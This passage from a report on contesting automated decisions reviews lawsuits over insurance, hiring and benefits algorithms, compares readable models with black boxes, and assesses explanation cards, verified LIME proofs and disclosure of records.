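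The patients also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90 per cent. They infer this from denials overturned on appeal, which are not representative of all denials. Internal records of how often reviewers departed from the tool's predictions would be more relevant to the contract claims. Those records would still need careful interpretation, since reviewers might agree with a good prediction after examining the patient properly.

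### Hiring scores that applicants do not see

Rejected job applicants in the United States have no general right to reasons like the one ECOA gives refused borrowers. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) seeks similar information through consumer reporting law. The complaint concerns Eightfold, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a particular job.

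Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and did not get an interview. PayPal used Eightfold's software, which, according to the complaint, combines applicants' own information with employers' data, material from sites such as LinkedIn, and inferences about people's characteristics. Kistler alleges that nobody gave her a copy of the report on her or a chance to dispute it. Eightfold denies the allegations and, in a reply quoted by the National Law Review, says its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers".

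If the match score counts as a consumer report, the FCRA requires an employer to give applicants a copy and a description of their rights before rejecting them because of it. The company that compiled the report must also, on request, disclose the information it holds and its sources, and must investigate entries that the applicant disputes. The National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs can make this case without proving that the scores are biased or inaccurate.

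The main legal dispute is whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It argued that it supplies software for employers' internal use and that the FCRA does not cover such software. The complaint relies partly on a 2024 CFPB circular, under which a company that scores workers could be covered if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The CFPB rescinded the circular in May 2025. The plaintiffs can still argue that the statute itself covers such companies, but they no longer have the agency's support.

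The plaintiffs filed the case in a California state court in January 2026, and it then moved to federal court (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Eightfold's motion to dismiss concerns only whether the law could apply, so it does not settle what data Eightfold collected about Kistler or whether PayPal rejected her because of a score.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants might get more data than explanation. The FCRA's right to see one's file has an exception for risk scores and other predictors, which Eightfold could try to apply to the match score. The separate duty to provide a copy of the report before rejecting someone might still cover the score. But neither duty requires an explanation of how the software weighed each entry. Without one, an applicant could still correct a wrong job title, but would have much less basis for challenging a low score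 drawn from an accurate file.

*Mobley v. Workday* raises a different claim, that screening software discriminates by race, age, sex or disability. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features and was rejected every time (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). One of these features rates how well an applicant's skills match a job posting as strong, good, fair or low.

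To show a pattern of discrimination, Mobley and the other plaintiffs need evidence about many applicants. The court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers and Workday is not free to access them. It also distinguished what Workday's own AI does from screening on criteria an employer chose. An explanation of the match rating would therefore not cover a rejection caused by the employer's settings.

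The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In June 2026 it allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A hearing on whether the case can continue as a full class action is due on 9 March 2027.

### What settled or advanced the cases

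The table separates the evidence or legal point that mattered most from the part that explanations of individual decisions had in each dispute.

| Case | What settled or advanced it | Part of individual explanations | Outcome or latest step described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest | Internal records and policies | Alleged to be inaccurate or missing | Settlement without admission, 2025 |
| Apple Card | Data on nearly 400,000 applicants | Supported the regulator's conclusion | No violation found, 2021 |
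| Houston teachers | Nobody affected could verify the scores | None | Settlement, 2017 |
| Idaho Medicaid | The formula and the data behind it | None | Due process violation found, 2016; settlement, 2017 |
| Arkansas Medicaid | Failure to follow rule-making procedure | None | Rule struck down, 2018 |
| Uber and Ola rulings | Lack of real human involvement; drivers' right to information | Ordered as a remedy | Disclosure orders, 2023 |
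| Uber fine | Automated deactivation and poor information | None | Fine under appeal |
| UnitedHealth | Promise that clinicians would decide | Tool's reports allegedly withheld | Two contract claims allowed to proceed, 2025 |
| Kistler v. Eightfold | Undecided: whether the score is a consumer report | None | Motion to dismiss, April 2026 |
| Mobley v. Workday | Undecided: whether the tools discriminate | None | Class hearing due in March 2027 |

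No post-hoc explanation decided any of these ten cases. The Apple Card inquiry comes closest, but its conclusion about discrimination rested mainly on the regression and the review of the bank's policies. In four cases, the main issue was access to records, data or a calculation. In three, the central issue was the proved or alleged absence of a human. A procedural failure decided the Arkansas case, and the main questions in the two hiring cases remain undecided.

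Post-hoc explanations may still be useful for contestation despite this count. In Houston, Idaho and Arkansas, people were challenging formulas or fixed rules that an expert could in principle have read directly, so a method such as SHAP would have been a poor substitute for the calculation itself. In the cases about human involvement, even a perfect explanation of the software would not have answered the main question.

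None of the disputes depended on whether an explanation would have changed on another run or with another reference profile. This is only weak evidence that such instability is harmless, because people who receive one letter cannot see the other explanations they might have received. Earnest's settlement lets the attorney general request relevant records but does not give refused applicants the same access.

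The people who obtained decisive evidence usually had institutional help. Regulators could demand internal files from Earnest and Goldman Sachs, a union backed the Houston teachers, and civil liberties or legal aid lawyers represented the Medicaid recipients. The French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Most remedies also applied to a whole group. A ruling that a formula is unreliable can protect thousands of people, but an applicant with one wrong entry in a file needs a quick correction and may never find a lawyer willing to take the case.

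These ten cases are not a representative sample of automated decisions, or even of disputes about them. Lawsuits are more likely when an institution keeps its method secret, when many people have the same complaint or when the possible damages justify the cost of suing. If a bank's letter reveals a wrong income figure and the bank corrects it after a phone call, the explanation has worked, but the case never reaches court. Some people never sue because they do not know software was involved. The cases show which kinds of evidence can succeed, but not how often explanations help people.

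## Tests of alternatives to a single post-hoc explanation

In Idaho and Arkansas, people found mistakes by examining the rules or data behind a decision, which a list of reasons would not have included. Researchers have also proposed building models that people can read, stating how widely each explanation applies, and proving that software computed the explanation as declared. The evidence for these proposals is mostly accuracy figures, theorems and computing times. Hardly any tests have involved the people who would use them.

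### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should replace black boxes rather than explain them. An explanation that reproduced a complex model exactly would be a copy of the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model for 90 per cent of people, the other 10 per cent receive a false explanation and cannot tell that it is false. This argument is strongest against LIME, which fits a simpler model to approximate the original. An exact Shapley value describes only how much a feature contributes to the gap between a person's score and that of a reference profile, and this description can be correct.

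Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with only three rules had an error rate similar to that of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could apply these rules to their own record in seconds. Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

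Recent studies show how much accuracy an institution might lose by using a readable model. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on loan data. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) covers 2,353 intensive care stays, and *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2026) uses Romanian hospital records. The table compares logistic regression, a standard readable model, with the best boosted trees in each test. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who had the predicted outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

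| Prediction | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default, 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 |
| Loan default, 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 |
| Loan default, only 750 records | 0.673 | 0.677 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| Sepsis outcome, diagnoses included | 0.811 | 0.862 |
| Sepsis outcome, diagnoses left out | 0.720 | 0.687 |

Logistic regression fell furthest behind on large loan datasets with many defaults. It performed about as well as boosted trees when Baesens and colleagues removed most of the defaults or cut each dataset to 750 records. TabPFN-3, a large neural network pretrained on other tables of data, beat both in all three credit tests. The gap in intensive care could be due to chance, since the data included only 191 deaths and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

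A less accurate model harms applicants as well as the lender. At the same approval rate, a lender that ranks applicants less accurately will usually refuse more of those who would have repaid.

Additive models are also readable, and they can represent more complicated patterns than logistic regression. They give each input its own curve, which people can inspect, and add up the results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The 33 methods in the credit comparison included none of these newer additive models, so the gap of 0.054 in the first row probably overstates how much performance a lender would lose by using a readable model.

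*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.900 for an additive model and 0.917 for a black box. It still favours keeping the black box and explaining it, because predictions built from the explanations alone were almost as accurate as the black box's own. That result shows that the explanations capture the model's general pattern, but not that the reasons in a particular applicant's letter are right.

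Benchmarks on fixed datasets also don't test part of Rudin's case. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. But reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

The burden of building readable models falls mostly on developers. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven readable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found that none was consistently best, so a developer may have to try several. Methods that searched for the simplest model also took much longer to train. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a shortcut that uses post-hoc explanations of a black box to choose a few inputs, then builds a readable model from them. The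 resulting model kept the predictive performance. Vendors may also resist readable models because customers have little reason to pay for each prediction if they can apply the rules themselves.

### When a readable model's reasons change

Retraining a readable model can change the reasons given for its decisions, as it can with a black box. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated an outcome that depended directly on three inputs. A fourth input almost entirely determined one of the three, so it could take that input's place. Additive models had a typical error of 0.528 with the three direct inputs and 0.539 with the substitute. A perfect model would have had an error of 0.5. A developer would have little basis for preferring either model, but the choice would change the reasons given for a decision.

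The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose every past borrower's salary equalled their total income. A rule based on salary and a rule based on total income would give those borrowers the same scores, and the lender could adopt either. A new applicant with a large bonus would do better under the rule based on total income. Averaging over many models could show that the two inputs were interchangeable, but not which one the lender should use.

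As with black boxes, this is a bigger problem for recourse than for contestation, because an applicant contesting a refusal can still see the exact rule that led to it. Seeing the rule also helps reviewers and auditors, though they can misread even an accurate one. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* (Clark et al., 2025) shows that an input unrelated to the outcome can receive weight because it cancels out noise in another input. A clinician would therefore be wrong to treat every weighted input as a sign of disease.

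A readable model also doesn't determine which reasons belong in a short notice. Even with the simple lending rule used earlier, the main reason for refusal depended on the reference profile. Applicants can avoid this ambiguity only if the lender gives them the rule itself, so that they can work out the effect of any change.

### Explanation cards

A counterfactual letter describes one profile that would pass, so the applicant has to guess which others would. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose adding a plain-language account of how far the advice holds.

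Their example is a model trained on a corrected version of the German credit data. It refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also works for larger savings, but only if the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants could lead to another refusal. The card also describes a group of similar applicants, who are under 26.5 and have no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. The model refuses them for the same reason, and they would get the same advice.

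The warning about the checking account is the most useful part of the card. Someone who read only the counterfactual might open both accounts on the same day and be puzzled by a second refusal. But a 26-year-old applicant who needs a year to save the money cannot tell from the card whether the advice will still work after they pass 26.5. The card also describes only the current model and does not commit the lender to approving anyone after retraining.

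Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a guaranteed region around it reveals something about how the model treats other cases, even if the model could be any continuous function. The theorem holds even for a tiny region, so the card has to give the region's size for the applicant to judge whether the advice is practical.

The loan example is an easy case because the model is a single decision tree. Each path through the tree sets limits on the inputs, and software can read the guaranteed region from those limits. A lender with such a tree could simply show applicants the path. Finding a guaranteed region is harder for hundreds of combined trees or a neural network, and the example doesn't show how large the region would be for those models.

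A second card helps doctors review a prediction of heart disease. It shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and how much each prediction could change if the patient's age were different. In one case, the SHAP values seemed to show that risk rose with age, but raising the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The card reveals such conflicts by showing a wide range of possible changes.

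Günther and colleagues leave user tests of both cards to future work. In the internship experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, participants tended to follow a counterfactual even when another plan was faster. Future studies could test whether a card makes such users more careful or whether they read only its first sentence.

The provider has to do the extra analysis, though templates can automate the writing. Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers meet the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. Under a 2026 amendment, those duties apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

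### Proving that the software followed the declared method

A bank could make its decisions with one model and explain them with another, or rerun an explanation method until it produced a convenient reason. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to prevent both without making the bank reveal its model.

The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the model's weights but prevents the bank from changing them unnoticed. For each application, the bank then sends the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the predictions and that the software ran LIME correctly with the declared settings. The bank and the applicant each supply a random number, and the software uses both to draw LIME's altered copies of the application, so the bank cannot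 choose a favourable sample.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets, two of them about credit. With small neural networks, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors and at most 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. A version that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes. These times would be acceptable for a loan application, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. The companies in the FinRegLab evaluation used models with hundreds of inputs, so the results are of little use for estimating the time and computation a real lender would need.

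The proof also doesn't show whether LIME was a sensible choice. ExpProof would certify the local linear fit in the earlier lending example, which ranked income first even for people with very heavy debts. It would also certify an explanation based on a wrong income figure, because it checks only the calculation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations and commit to that model from the start.

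Verified computation is therefore most useful for audit, and for contestation when the applicant suspects that the bank swapped models. It does not improve the advice applicants receive for recourse. The lender pays to produce the proofs, and applicants would need software or an organisation they trust to check them. A regulator who can already inspect and rerun the model, as Massachusetts can in effect do with Earnest, would gain less from a proof.

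### Disclosing the data, the rules and the reviewer's record

Rudin gives a simple reason to show people their whole file. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. With exactly 130 independent entries, the figure is 73 per cent:

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a record with three entries has about a 3 per cent chance of containing an error. If a lender picked four of the 130 inputs at random to name in a notice, any given entry would appear only 3 per cent of the time. An error that affected the decision should appear in real notices more often than that, because it is more likely to be among the main reasons. The 1 per cent rate is an assumption, and many errors would not change the decision, but the calculation supports Huang and Grote's view that showing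 people the record is a more reliable way to find data errors than giving them a counterfactual.

The Idaho and Arkansas cases provide some evidence that disclosure helps people challenge decisions, but the people in them had lawyers and sometimes experts to examine the material. There was no comparison group of similar people who received only a notice, so the cases cannot show how much disclosure raises the chance of success, especially for someone acting alone. An experiment with planted errors could measure this by giving some people the full file and others an ordinary notice.

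Disclosing the rules can also support recourse by letting people compare several ways to qualify. Lenders may object that applicants would game the rules. Rudin replies that if a system is easy to game, its designers probably built it badly, since raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. Her argument holds for inputs that affect repayment, such as debt, but not for those that only predict it, such as having a telephone. A lender that published its rules might therefore have to drop some inputs and accept less accurate predictions.

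Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes a way to record the reasoning behind decisions that involve language models. In a scenario about benefits, a language model reads the application and suggests values for facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, then calculates whether the applicant is eligible and records each step, so the applicant could point to the one they dispute. The design is untested. Leonelli considers translating text into variables an unsolved problem, but the record would let an applicant see if the language model had misread a payslip.

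To show what a human reviewer did, an institution would have to record which evidence the reviewer opened, whether they saw the score first, and why they agreed or disagreed with it, because a trace of the software does not capture this. Such a record could have helped settle whether Uber's staff really reviewed the drivers' deactivations. It would be weaker evidence of independent judgment, since biased predictions can mislead even reviewers who have the patient's details, as Jabbour and colleagues found.

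The institution pays to compile and store these records, and has to remove other people's personal data before releasing the records. For the person affected, checking 130 entries takes much longer than reading four reasons. People given both the short list and the full file could start with the entries most likely to be wrong, then check the rest if those are correct.
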